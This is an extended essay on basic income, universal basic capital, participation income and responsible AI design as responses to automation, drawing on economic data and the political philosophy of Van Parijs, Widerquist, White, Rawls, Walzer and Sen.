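# Freedom and Justice in an AI Economy: Basic Income and Its Alternatives

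## Automation, income and the meanings of freedom

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every member of a society, with no means test or work requirement. Philosophers and economists debated the idea long before anyone worried about artificial intelligence, but AI has given them a new reason to debate it. If machines take over much of the work that people now do for pay, most households may no longer get their income from wages, and society will need another way to share what it produces.

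There are several alternatives to universal basic income (UBI). Universal basic capital would give every person a stake in income-earning assets such as company shares. A job guarantee would offer paid work to anyone who wants it, and universal basic services would provide free necessities such as housing, transport and health care. Others would intervene while engineers are still designing the technology, so that fewer people need compensation. People choose among these proposals partly on economic grounds and partly according to what they mean by freedom and justice.

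### How automation moves income

People get income mainly from work and from things they own, which bring in profits, dividends, interest and rent. Economists call the part of national income that goes to workers the labour share and the part that goes to owners the capital share. When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, it stops paying the worker and starts paying the machine's owner, which shifts income from labour to capital. But cheaper production also makes the economy richer, which increases spending on the work people still do, and machines that help workers can make them worth more to employers. Whether the labour share falls depends on which effects are larger.

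A falling labour share matters mainly because capital is unequally owned. If every household owned about the same amount, each would gain in dividends what it lost in wages. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that everyone has one brain, whereas people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. They compare Gini coefficients, which run from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They expect ownership of AI to be even more unequal, because frontier models cost so much to train that a handful of companies dominate the market.

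In a toy economy with two households, output is 100 units a year and the labour share is 60%. Each household earns 30 in wages. One owns 10% of the capital and the other 90%, so they receive 4 and 36 of the remaining 40 units, and their total incomes are 34 and 66. Then AI triples output to 300 and cuts the labour share to 5%. Wages fall to 7.5 each. Capital income rises to 285, which splits into 28.5 and 256.5, so total incomes become 36 and 264. The middle column of the table below shows a milder case.

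| | Before automation | Milder automation | Near-full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Labour share | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Wages of each household | 30 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| Capital income, poorer and richer household | 4 and 36 | 7.5 and 67.5 | 28.5 and 256.5 |
| Total income, poorer and richer household | 34 and 66 | 45 and 105 | 36 and 264 |
| Poorer household's part of all income | 34% | 30% | 12% |

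The poorer household gains 2 units, but its share of the total falls from 34% to 12%. The richer household becomes four times as rich. The poorer household would have done better in the milder case, even though output would have been half as large, because its wages would have held up.

The household's share of all income is 10% plus 40% of the labour share, so as the labour share approaches zero, its share of income approaches its share of capital. Its small gain also depends on how much output grows. At a labour share of 5%, the household receives 12% of output, so output has to reach about 283 for it to break even. If AI had only doubled output, its income would have dropped to 24. A household with no capital would have gone from 30 to 7.5 even as output tripled. Because stock ownership is so concentrated, many real families are closer to that last case.

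### Three degrees of automation

How far the labour share falls depends on how much AI can do without people. In Growiec and colleagues' model, production requires both physical capital, including buildings, machines, robots and computer chips, and instructions that tell the capital what to do. People and AI can both supply the instructions.

The mildest possibility is that AI remains a tool. A programmer produces more with a coding assistant, but the assistant produces nothing useful without the programmer, so human thinking remains the scarce input. In the model, inequality rises for a while as AI's owners earn income from it, then gradually falls back towards its old level.

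Under partial automation, AI performs some essential tasks alone while others still need a person, so workers move into the remaining tasks. In the model, this crowding doesn't push their pay down for good, because those tasks become the bottleneck for everything else. Economists call the mechanism Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that a string quartet takes as many musician-hours to perform as it did two centuries ago, yet musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's. As AI makes other things cheap, a growing part of spending goes to the slow human part, and labour eventually recovers its share of income, though this may take a long time. In the meantime, people who do the hard-to-automate parts of a job earn more, while people whose whole job AI can do earn no more than it costs to run the AI.

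Full automation leaves no essential task that only people can do. The labour share of income then falls towards zero, and the share going to physical capital rises towards 100%. In the long run of this model, even AI software earns little, because it can be copied to all available hardware, while chips and robots remain scarce. People might still have jobs, since some would work for any wage, but wages would no longer support anyone. Manual workers might keep their jobs longer than office workers if robots lag behind software.

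If AI remains a tool or automation is partial, most households will still live mainly on wages, so wage supplements and job guarantees remain workable, and a cash payment can support people through the transition. Growiec and colleagues conclude that under full automation, only policies that target the ownership of capital or the income from it will reduce inequality. A UBI funded by taxes on wages would lose its revenue as wages disappeared.

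Growiec and colleagues say that full automation is a scenario and does not describe the economy of 2026. Their model leaves markets and people's preferences mostly open, so it gives the direction of change but not its size or timing. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) lay out four possible futures for the US budget without assigning probabilities to them. In the harshest, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than the Congressional Budget Office projects, the unemployment rate rises by 2 points, labour force participation falls by 4 points, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth. Even this grim outcome would leave most working-age people in work. They also mention, but do not model, the possibility that AI helps less-educated workers most and narrows income gaps.

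### The United States in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share of US nonfarm business output at 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the preceding year, output per hour rose 2.4% while hourly pay, after inflation, rose 0.7%. As in the toy economy, workers' pay is rising while their share of output falls, though the changes are much smaller.

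A second measure compares workers' pay and benefits with gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy, including government. Workers received 49.6% of it in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which their share is below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show a fall in workers' share.

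AI probably explains little of the long decline in labor's share of national income. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, after decades in which the share stayed between 60% and 65%. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. Most of the drop therefore came before chatbots were widely available. AI may explain some of the latest slide, but the official series does not separate causes.

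Evidence on jobs is more direct but still hard to interpret. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the layoffs that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, about 21% of the total and up 160% from the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). A company may, however, prefer crediting new technology to admitting weak sales. The monthly numbers are also volatile and rose from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November. Meanwhile, total announced cuts fell 41%, to 692,510, according to Challenger's own summary by Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

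Unemployment has not surged either. It fell to 4% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Research by the bank Goldman Sachs in August found AI's effects visible in employment data but confined to a narrow set of industries and workers (quoted in Wilkins, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, 2026). Marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology have suffered most. Goldman counts 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI since May 2023, against 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres (reported in Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). The new jobs do little for a laid-off graphic designer, who is unlikely to become an electrician.

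Layoff counts also miss the people whom firms never hire. Faisal (2026) reports in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that a Stanford study from August found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. If that holds up, the first losses are falling on people starting their working lives.

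### Four ideas of freedom and one dispatcher

Suppose income does move from work to ownership, and the state makes up the difference in full. Would anything still be wrong? Consider a freight company dispatcher who has spent fifteen years matching loads to drivers, routing drivers around snow and closed bridges, and remembering which of them would take a Friday run. The company installs an AI system that does all this at a fraction of the cost, and lets her go. The state then pays her old wage every month.

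On one long-standing view, the dispatcher has lost no freedom. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin described a kind of freedom that consists in not being interfered with by other people, which philosophers call non-interference or negative liberty. Being unable to do something, such as jump ten feet into the air, does not in itself make a person unfree in this sense. The company was entitled to end the dispatcher's contract, nobody forbids her to work, and nobody tells her how to spend the money. On this view, if anyone has a complaint, it is the taxpayers who fund her. Defenders of negative liberty often distrust large transfers for that reason, though Friedrich Hayek, who held a version of the idea, accepted a guaranteed minimum income.

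The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs finds this view of freedom too narrow. Someone who has a passport but cannot buy a ticket has the right to travel without the means to do it. Van Parijs's case for a basic income starts from what he calls real freedom, which is having both the right and the means to do what one might want to do. By this test the dispatcher seems to have gained freedom, since she has the same income and perhaps forty more free hours a week. She can no longer choose to be a dispatcher, but she has many new options.

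If output triples while her payment stays at her old wage, she can still buy as much bread as before, but people whose incomes have grown will outbid her for a house near a good school. Growiec and colleagues argue more generally that a fixed UBI soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy.

Republican philosophers, who have no connection to the American party, would first ask who controls the payment. For Philip Pettit, freedom is non-domination, which means that nobody holds unchecked power over you, even power they never use. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave looks free by Berlin's standard, but everything the slave does depends on the master's mood. The dispatcher used to depend on a boss, within limits set by labour law and her ability to quit. Now she depends on a government department for her whole income. If a statute fixes the payment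 and courts will enforce it, she may have less to fear than she did at work. If a minister can cut it at will, she depends on the minister's goodwill even in years when the money arrives on time. She has also lost the bargaining power she had when the company needed her work, because the department needs nothing from her.

Amartya Sen's capability approach focuses on what a person is able to do and be. Income is only a means to that, and people differ in what they can do with it. A wheelchair user finds it harder to get around a town full of stairs than a walker with the same income. So the dispatcher's unchanged income is weak evidence that she is as free as before. At work she could use a skill that took years to build, and drivers relied on her. Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach alongside Sen, includes work with mutual recognition among colleagues in her list of central capabilities.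 The dispatcher may find substitutes in a volunteer ambulance service or a night class, if her town has them. Even if she hated the job, Sen's approach counts the lost option, along with the new ones that her free time allows, but it has no fixed way to weigh them against each other.

### Primary goods and the position of the worst off

None of these ideas of freedom determines by itself how large anyone's share of income should be. Much of the argument about shares starts from the American philosopher John Rawls, who measured how well off people are by their primary goods, which are the things any citizen needs whatever their aims, such as rights, opportunities, income and the bases of self-respect. Rawls asked which rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it. Someone who might end up in either household in the toy economy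 has good reason to care about the poorer one.

Rawls thought such people would secure equal basic liberties first and then fair equality of opportunity. Any remaining inequalities would have to satisfy the difference principle, which requires them to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Automation raised the poorer household's income from 34 to 36, but that gain alone does not satisfy the principle. Gabriel (2022) stresses in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that the worst off must do as well as they can relative to the available alternatives, not just better than under the status quo. Suppose a tax on capital discouraged investment, so that output reached only 240 instead of 300, but left the poorer household with 80. Under the principle, 80 and 160 is better than 36 and 264, despite the lower output. It requires transfers to continue until a further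 one would leave the poorer household with less.

Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, also doubts that transfers after the fact are enough. Primary goods include the social bases of self-respect, roughly the conditions that let people see their aims as worth pursuing, and Gabriel argues that designers have chances to prevent inequality that disappear once a system is in place. The freight company might have bought a system that proposed routes and left the decisions to the dispatcher. A Rawlsian would compare that system with the one that replaced her, counting her standing as well as her pay, and would also ask how each affected anyone worse off than she is. The weakest part of the argument is the factual claim that a state payment leaves people with less self-respect than a job, which Gabriel does not try to establish. A payment to every citizen might carry less stigma than one given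 only to people whom machines have replaced.

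## Basic income as the means to real freedom

Philippe Van Parijs would have paid the dispatcher a basic income while she still had her job, and the same amount to her boss and to a neighbour who has never looked for work. Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019), in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, base their case mainly on a theory of what makes a society free. They write that their case is "emphatically not" that "the robots are coming", and they doubt that machines will abruptly put tens of millions of people out of work. They do think that technology and globalisation are widening the gap between high and low earners, which makes a basic income more useful.

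### From freedom to an income

Van Parijs set out the theory in *Real Freedom for All* (1995), and Gough summarises it in a critical review, *Justifying Basic Income?* (1996). In Van Parijs's view, a free society enforces a system of rights under which each person owns herself, and gives each person the greatest possible opportunity to do whatever she might want to do. He calls rights and self-ownership alone formal freedom, which becomes real freedom when people also have that opportunity.

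Van Parijs writes "might want" because people can learn to want less. A prisoner who came to love her cell could do everything she wanted, but she would still be in prison. Since no society can give everyone unlimited opportunity, he adapts Rawls's difference principle to require that the person with the fewest opportunities have at least as many as the worst-placed person would have under any other feasible arrangement.

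Opportunity here means a choice among whole lives, including how much of one's life to spend working, so Van Parijs rejects any duty to work in return for the income. He also rejects means tests. Means-tested benefits arrive late, some people never claim them, and giving up a steady benefit for a job that may end within a month is risky. A basic income doesn't depend on whom a person lives with or where in the country she lives. It is paid mostly in cash so that she can choose how to use it, though Van Parijs would provide some things in kind, such as policing and basic education. It is paid in instalments because a young person could waste a lump sum and be destitute in old age.

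The basic income should be as high as society can sustain. In the two-household economy, suppose a 40% tax leaves output at 100 and raises 40. At 60%, people work and invest less, output falls to 80 and the tax raises 48. At 75%, output falls to 60 and the tax raises 45. Van Parijs would choose 60%, which pays each household 24, because he is thinking of someone who has nothing but the grant. He adds that the next generation must be no worse off than this one.

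Disabled people have a prior claim on the revenue, and Gough points out that in poor countries this claim could leave nothing for a basic income. He also objects that Van Parijs would compensate a person for a disability only if everyone in the society would rather not have it, so a single person who preferred blindness could cancel every blind person's claim. Van Parijs hopes that such cases would be rare in a large, open society.

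A basic income would give the dispatcher more choice about work as well as leisure. In *Real Freedom for All*, Van Parijs notes that a higher grant makes it easier to become self-employed, to work part-time, or to accept lower pay for a job that offers training. Pay for unpleasant jobs might rise, because people who now have to take them could hold out for more.

### Scarce jobs as assets

Van Parijs's theory sets the size of the grant, but workers may still ask why he would tax them to pay for it. His answer starts from the idea that everyone has an equal claim to external assets, meaning valuable things such as land that, unlike talents, come from outside a person. He imagines that Lazy, who loves leisure, and Crazy, who loves money, each own half of an island. Lazy can lease some land to Crazy and live partly on the rent. Crazy has no grounds for complaint, since the land was Lazy's to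 lease.

Taxes on natural resources and inheritances alone would pay for very little. In an article reprinted in the anthology *Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013), the British political theorist Stuart White quotes Van Parijs's own estimate, which runs from "the pathetically low to the frankly negligible". To fund a larger grant, Van Parijs counts jobs as assets too.

Employers often pay more than they need to fill a job, partly because better-paid workers quit less and try harder. At that wage, more people want the jobs than can have them. Those who get one receive an employment rent, the difference between their wage and the lower wage at which the number of applicants would match the number of jobs.

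Suppose there are ten equally able people and six jobs paying $300 a week, which any of the ten would do for $200. Each job carries a rent of $100. If all ten have an equal right to the jobs, they can auction them. Bidding pushes the price of a job up to $100, the auction raises $600, and everyone gets $60. Those who work end up with $260 and those who don't with $60. The $200 difference just makes up for the trouble of working, so nobody has reason to envy anyone else.

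No government could auction every job, so Van Parijs proposes an income tax instead, at the rate that raises the most money. The tax would cover wages, self-employment, interest and dividends. He argues that large rents can exist even when everyone has a job, since people in bad jobs could often do better jobs for the going wage or a little less.

The weak point is the claim that people have a share in jobs they don't want. According to a post by BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network, the social policy scholar David Piachaud thinks Van Parijs fatally ignores the difference between people who can't find work and people who don't want it. In another chapter of the anthology, the philosopher Gijs van Donselaar calls it parasitic to sell access to assets one has no interest in. Suppose one of the ten would rather surf than work at any of these wages. The other nine would be better off if he had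 never existed, because they would split the $600 nine ways and get about $67 each.

Van Parijs can answer that people may own something without wanting to use it. Someone who inherits a farm and hates farming can still lease it. This answer works if a job is like a farm, but a farm would exist without the neighbours, while a job exists only because other people produce and buy things. *Real Freedom for All Revisited* (2017) keeps the proposal for the highest sustainable basic income but drops the argument that jobs are assets.

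Even if everyone has an equal claim to the revenue, it doesn't follow that everyone should get it as an unconditional income. The political theorist Robert van der Veen and the economist Loek Groot argue that the same taxes could fund "basic wage packages", which combine income with work that anyone can do. Van Parijs and Vanderborght concede that each scheme would open some options for the worst off that the other closes. So the goal of giving the least free as much real freedom as possible doesn't favor a basic income over basic wage packages, and they admit that "real freedom for all" is a somewhat misleading label. Their remaining argument is that the state should be neutral between ways of life. They argue that a state that pays people to work could as well pay them to pray or to jump on one foot. The comparison is unfair to work, because a nurse's shift benefits other people, unlike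 jumping on one foot.

### The power to refuse

In *Why we demand an unconditional basic income*, Karl Widerquist supports a basic income but thinks real freedom is the wrong foundation for it. He points out that roads, free services and guaranteed jobs also let people do things they might want to do, and nobody knows how to add these freedoms up. The highest sustainable basic income might also be too low to live on. He starts instead from the difference between a free person and a slave or serf, which he thinks is one of status, not degree. A free person can work with anyone who is willing and can refuse to serve anyone.

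Laws against slavery do not by themselves give people the power to say no. People need food, shelter and somewhere to be, and whoever controls access to those things can make them do almost anything. Widerquist argues that for most of human history people could hunt and gather without asking permission. Now governments, businesses and individuals claim the land, and most people reach adulthood with no direct access to what they need to live. They can turn down any particular employer but not all of them. In *Freedom as the Power to Say No* (2013) he calls people in this position effectively forced labourers. The force comes from the property rules that the government makes, so no single employer is to blame.

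Widerquist's argument explains better than Van Parijs's why the income must be unconditional and cover basic needs. Anyone who enforced a condition could use it to make people serve, and a recipient whose payment runs out in the second week of the month cannot refuse work. Widerquist also has in mind a parent whose spouse controls the money and a disabled person dealing with an intrusive welfare office.

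Van Parijs and Vanderborght would start with a lower payment. They suggest giving each person about half of what social assistance gives a couple, with means-tested top-ups for those who need more, and they say the freedom to refuse a job is a matter of degree. A warehouse worker who needs $1,500 a month and gets $600 must still take a job, but she can hold out longer for a decent one. Widerquist's sharp line between free and unfree leaves out this gain, although he is right that her employer still knows she will have to come back to work.

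Widerquist's history is less convincing as a guide to how much people should get. Hunting and gathering took effort, and the land never supported anyone unwilling to work. A person shut out of the forest has lost the chance to live by her own work, but a basic income gives her a living without it. He can reply that nobody is offering to return the forest and that cash is the best substitute in a market economy. That supports compensation, but it doesn't show that it must cover all of a person's basic needs.

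### What the AI forecasts add

The heads of AI companies base their case for basic income on a prediction about the job market. Knight (2026) quotes several of them in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that if AI displaces a great many workers and permanently lowers the demand for labour, "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force" will probably be necessary. He mentions UBI as one option, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains. A payment to a fraction of the labour force would not be universal, however, and his whole proposal depends on displacement being both large and lasting.

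Elon Musk is much less guarded, predicting that AI and robotics will make work optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15. He promises a "universal high income" with no poverty and no need to save. In the remarks Knight quotes, Musk describes how rich he expects the world to be, but does not say which tax or fund would transfer money from the robots' owners to everyone else.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told *The Atlantic* in May 2026 that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough. He now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", a share of computing power for each person, so that citizens own part of what AI produces. This fits Growiec and colleagues' doubts about a fixed payment in a growing economy. Van Parijs's version partly avoids this problem because it sets the payment at the highest sustainable level, which rises as the tax base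 grows.

Knight thinks that AI leaders want a basic income partly to keep up demand for their products and to keep politics stable. The economist Robert Reich, whom he also quotes, hopes they will realise how much they need customers with money to spend. Those reasons might persuade a company, but they give recipients no claim to the money. If the owners of AI could sell enough to each other, or keep order without paying, those reasons would no longer apply, but Van Parijs and Widerquist would still want a basic income.

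Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income*, reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, long cautious about basic income, has said that it deserves serious consideration because AI could transform work. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, went further and suggested that it could cushion the disruption. Andrea Nahles, who heads the Federal Employment Agency, estimates that AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and that a similar number of new ones may appear. Because her estimate implies little or no net loss of jobs, it supports retraining and temporary aid but provides almost no support for a permanent income for everyone. That needs a different argument, such as Van Parijs's or Widerquist's.

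### Should surfers live on other people's work?

Most people who oppose basic income on grounds of justice make some version of the reciprocity objection. They argue that somebody has to produce what the money buys, and that people who are able to help should not live off those who do.

In 1974 the economist Richard Musgrave objected that John Rawls's rule favouring the worst off would favour people who simply prefer leisure. Rawls replied by counting leisure as one of the advantages that justice distributes. If a standard working day is eight hours, a full-time worker has 16 hours left over, and someone who does not work has 24. Rawls treats the extra eight hours as worth exactly as much as the primary goods of the worst-off full-time worker, but he gives no reason for this valuation. On his view, people who surf all day off Malibu are no worse off than that worker, and they "must find a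 way to support themselves".

*Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (Van Parijs, 1991) defends a basic income even for people who choose not to work. It compares Crazy, who wants to work long hours for a high income, with Lazy, who prefers leisure. Van Parijs argues that surfers, like Lazy, leave more land and jobs for everyone else, and that the people who use this land and hold these jobs should pay for them.

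White's version of the objection is the most careful, because it does not require people to earn what they get. He argues that those who willingly share in the benefits of social cooperation should "do their bit" by making some productive contribution if they can, though it may be smaller for people who find work harder. He grants that this duty barely applies to natural resources, since nobody's work created them, so he has little objection to a small basic income funded by taxing them. But jobs are valuable because they give access to what people produce together, so he thinks a person who claims a share of their value without being willing to work takes advantage of those who do work.

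Donselaar, in *In Company of the Funny Sunny Surfer off Malibu*, groups the usual defences of the surfer into arguments from compensation, contribution and toleration. Van Parijs and Widerquist both argue from compensation. Widerquist adds that recipients do give something back by respecting other people's property. He argues that owners are the ones who violate reciprocity, because they shut others out of natural resources without paying for it.

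People also contribute by doing useful work that nobody pays for. Van Parijs and Vanderborght argue that a rule that recognises only paid work is biased against women, who do much of the unpaid caring. Officials also find it hard to tell who can't work from who won't. These points give even someone who believes in reciprocity a reason to favour a modest payment with no work test, but they do not support the claim of an able-bodied surfer with no dependants.

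The political philosopher Brian Barry accepts that some recipients would exploit workers and still thinks a subsistence-level basic income is worth having. White is fairly sympathetic, but replies that this argument works only if no other policy would bring the same benefits with less exploitation.

Another reply starts from Andrew Levine's observation, in the same anthology, that a right to idleness already exists but only the rich have it, because they can live without working. White's principle ought to apply to an heir as much as to a surfer, so anyone who invokes it against a basic income while leaving large inheritances alone is defending a privilege. There would be many more such heirs in an economy where most income goes to shareholders.

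Van Parijs and Vanderborght also separate two kinds of justice. They argue that reciprocity should govern a joint undertaking such as a street party or a family dinner, where everyone who eats should help, but not the basic entitlements that people bring to such undertakings. Van der Veen and Groot doubt that this distinction can be maintained, and Van Parijs and Vanderborght admit that it needs refining, since producing for a market is a kind of cooperation too.

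### When machines do most of the work

White's own argument contains an exception that is important for AI. In one example, five people on a desert island build machines over ten years and then die, and five new people arrive and find the machines. White thinks the newcomers should treat the machines as natural resources and share their value without any duty to work, because a person who takes a share is not living off the effort of anyone alive.

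An economy that machines ran without human labour would be much like that island. Surfers would take nothing from workers, because there would be no workers. Rawls's reply would fail too, since he says that a society that counts leisure as an advantage must make sure fruitful work is generally available. He could hardly count a dispatcher's empty days as a benefit when she had no job to turn down.

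But White's exception covers only what past generations made, and the people building AI are alive. The engineers and investors behind a data centre could object that a basic income takes the product of their effort and savings. That objection is about property, though, and most shareholders would be in no position to criticise the surfer for not working, since their returns don't come from work either.

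The objection still applies under partial automation. Suppose ten people need 400 hours of labour a week between them, so that each person's fair share is 40 hours. If machines cut the need to 40 hours, each share falls to four, and a surfer who skipped those hours would not be shirking much. But if the 40 hours are night shifts that only one nurse is trained to do, she can't share them, and she now supports nine people instead of working alongside them. *Should surfers be ostracized?* (Birnbaum, 2011) raises the general worry that basic income works only because some people choose to do necessary tasks that most people dislike equally.

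High pay would answer much of the nurse's complaint. She could refuse the shifts and live on her basic income, so the others would have to offer a high enough wage on top of it to make the work worthwhile to her. If they did, she would have a well-paid job that she chose, and it would be odd to call her exploited. She would have a much stronger complaint if they taxed away most of her wage to fund a larger basic income for themselves. The economy of 2026 is still very different from either island's. Wages make up about half of US national income, and a large basic income would depend mainly on other people's work.

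### Atkinson's participation income

The British economist Anthony Atkinson tried to answer the objection without returning to means tests. His participation income, which he proposed in 1996, would go to individuals whatever their other income, as long as they took part in society in some recognised way. This could mean paid work, looking for work, studying, caring for a child or an elderly relative, or approved volunteering. People who were sick, disabled or past retirement age would also qualify. Atkinson included the condition largely for political reasons, because he doubted that voters would accept an unconditional payment.

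He used a computer model of British taxes and benefits to estimate that a version of the scheme that cost the government nothing extra would have paid adults about £18.25 a week in 1992. If everyone the condition excluded had changed their behaviour to qualify, the payment would have fallen only to £17.75, which implies that the condition would have shut out roughly 3% of adults. The condition would therefore have saved little money and turned few surfers into workers, and its main effect would have been to reassure taxpayers.

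Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton think a participation income would fail in practice. If officials check participation loosely, the scheme becomes a basic income in all but name. If they accept only activities that are easy to verify, it moves towards workfare, where benefits depend on work. If they check everything thoroughly, it becomes expensive and intrusive. Van Parijs and Vanderborght share these doubts but would accept a participation income as a possible next step. Automation would make checking harder. Today a payslip can prove that most working-age adults qualify, but if paid work became rare, officials would have to decide whether most people's unpaid activities, such as community gardening, count.

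White's alternative needs less checking. He would keep ordinary benefits, with no time limit, for people who are looking for work, and add an unconditional income that each person could draw for only a few years of their working life. In one illustration, people could take up to £8,000 a year and £20,000 in total. They could leave a bad job or a bad marriage without asking an official, but they could not surf for decades at public expense. In *The Civic Minimum* (2003), White defends a fuller version that adds a grant for training or starting a business. The time-limited income would suit a dispatcher who needed two years to retrain. But if AI had permanently removed the jobs she could retrain for, she would use up the £20,000 in two and a half years at the maximum rate, then return to a benefit that requires her to look for work.

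## Designing AI around what each kind of work is for

Van Parijs, White and Atkinson all ask what the dispatcher should receive once software has replaced her. Santoni de Sio, Almeida and van den Hoven (2024), in *The future of work*, want the public involved earlier, while engineers and buyers are still deciding what the software will do. They first published the article online in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, and their examples are care robots and delivery apps, not chatbots. They propose going beyond basic income as compensation, a theory of justice concerned only with primary goods, and the usual meaning of capital.

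### From compensation to design

Santoni de Sio and colleagues propose responsible innovation as an alternative to compensation. Stone, Marin and van Grunsven, in *Before Responsible Innovation*, describe this as an attempt to build ethics into innovation so that technology develops in line with a society's values. For Santoni de Sio and colleagues, it means that "an inclusive and deliberate societal judgment" governs how AI develops. People other than the developers and their customers would take part in that judgment, early enough to change the result.

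The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, and that by the time the effects are clear, people have built too much around it to change it easily. In 2009 the Dutch Senate refused to make smart electricity meters compulsory, partly because frequent readings can reveal when people are at home, and parliament eventually let households refuse them. If someone had raised the privacy problem while engineers were designing the meters, they could have made the meters send less detailed readings.

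Before it signs the contract, the freight company should ask whether the software will send routes straight to the drivers or show the dispatcher several options with reasons. It should also ask whether a driver can report that a customer's yard is unsafe after dark. The Institute for the Future of Work's *An egalitarian future of work* similarly calls for policy to change who has power over technology, instead of correcting the split of profits between capital and labour afterwards.

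Van Parijs and Vanderborght intend their basic income as more than compensation, though, and it could also influence design, because a company whose workers can afford to quit has a reason to buy machines they can stand working with. But that reason lasts only as long as the company needs the workers. A basic income doesn't give a nursing home resident similar bargaining power, since she has no labour to withhold from the firm that builds the robot.

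### Spheres of justice and individual capabilities

Rawls's primary goods form a single list for the whole of society. The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that no single principle can govern every good, because each good has its own meaning for the people who share it, and that meaning indicates how they should distribute it. In his view, sick people should get medical care because they need it, and candidates should get jobs because they are qualified. Money can buy boats and holidays, and Walzer doesn't mind if some people own bigger boats, but he objects when success in one sphere lets people take over the others.

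Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed. One patient will die without it. Another would only recover a little faster with it, but offers $100,000. If the hospital sells the bed, it distributes medical care by the wrong principle. Equal incomes would not fix this, because the bed would go to whoever was willing to give up the most for it, and that might not be the sicker patient. Walzer's argument therefore implies a limit on what any cash payment can do, however generous.

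Following Walzer, Santoni de Sio and colleagues are interested in the goals, values and virtues of different social practices. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used chess to show how a practice can have its own aims. A child who plays only to win sweets has every reason to cheat, but a child who loves the game has none, because cheating can't give her what she enjoys about it. Similarly, a nurse whose bonus depends on clearing beds has a reason to discharge patients too early that the aims of nursing would never give her.

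The aims of a practice don't determine what each person can get out of it, so the framework adds Sen's capabilities. An AI tutor that only speaks might educate most of a class well but be useless to a deaf student. Sen's approach also protects people from the shared meanings that Walzer relies on. Nearly everyone in a village might agree that some families are born to clean latrines, but a child from one of those families would still be unable to become anything else.

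### The mind as capital

Capital usually means things that owners can buy and sell, such as machines, buildings and shares. Santoni de Sio and colleagues want the term to include mental capacities, because these create part of the value of AI-driven activities. The freight company's software, for instance, might have learned from fifteen years of the dispatcher's decisions, including which drivers she kept off the mountain road in January. The company owns the software, and she gets nothing for her contribution to it.

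Economists call skills that raise a worker's earnings human capital. A worker normally takes these skills with her when she resigns, which gives her some bargaining power with her employer. But if software has learned the skills from her, her employer can keep a copy. That might give her a claim to payment, or to some say over how the company uses the copy.

Calling the mind capital, however, risks valuing people only for what they add to production. The British think tank Autonomy, in *AI as threat or friend to workers?* (2026), contrasts human capital theory, which values abilities this way, with Sen's approach, which treats people as the purpose of production. If valued only as human capital, the dispatcher would be worth training only in what the software can't do yet. Autonomy wants AI to serve human capabilities and worries that the gig workers whose labour feeds AI already do machine-like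 work.

Naastepad and Houghton Budd, of Delft University of Technology, argue instead that the true role of capital is to enable human capacities. On this view, some of the profit from the software should fund whatever the dispatcher could learn to do next. That fits Sen's approach much better, but it leaves open whether the company or the state would owe her the training.

### Care robots

Santoni de Sio and colleagues apply their framework to four areas, of which healthcare robots show most clearly what a designer might do differently. *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026), a Delft thesis on robot design, describes a significant gap between the efficiency engineers pursue and the relationships care requires. Health services are turning to robots because they are short of staff, which makes it tempting to judge the robots only by the time they save.

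Suppose a nursing home has 40 residents who each need lifting four times a day, and each lift takes two carers six minutes. That uses 32 hours of carers' time a day. A lifting robot that needs only one carer would free 16 of those hours. An engineer who only wanted to cut costs would next try to remove the remaining carer.

A designer who followed the framework would first ask residents and carers what happens during a lift. The main purpose is to get someone safely from bed to chair, and a machine may do that better than two tired carers. But a lift is also when a carer notices a bruise or hears that a resident has stopped eating. The designer might therefore build a powered support that a carer guides by hand while facing the resident, rather than a robot that comes to the bedside alone.

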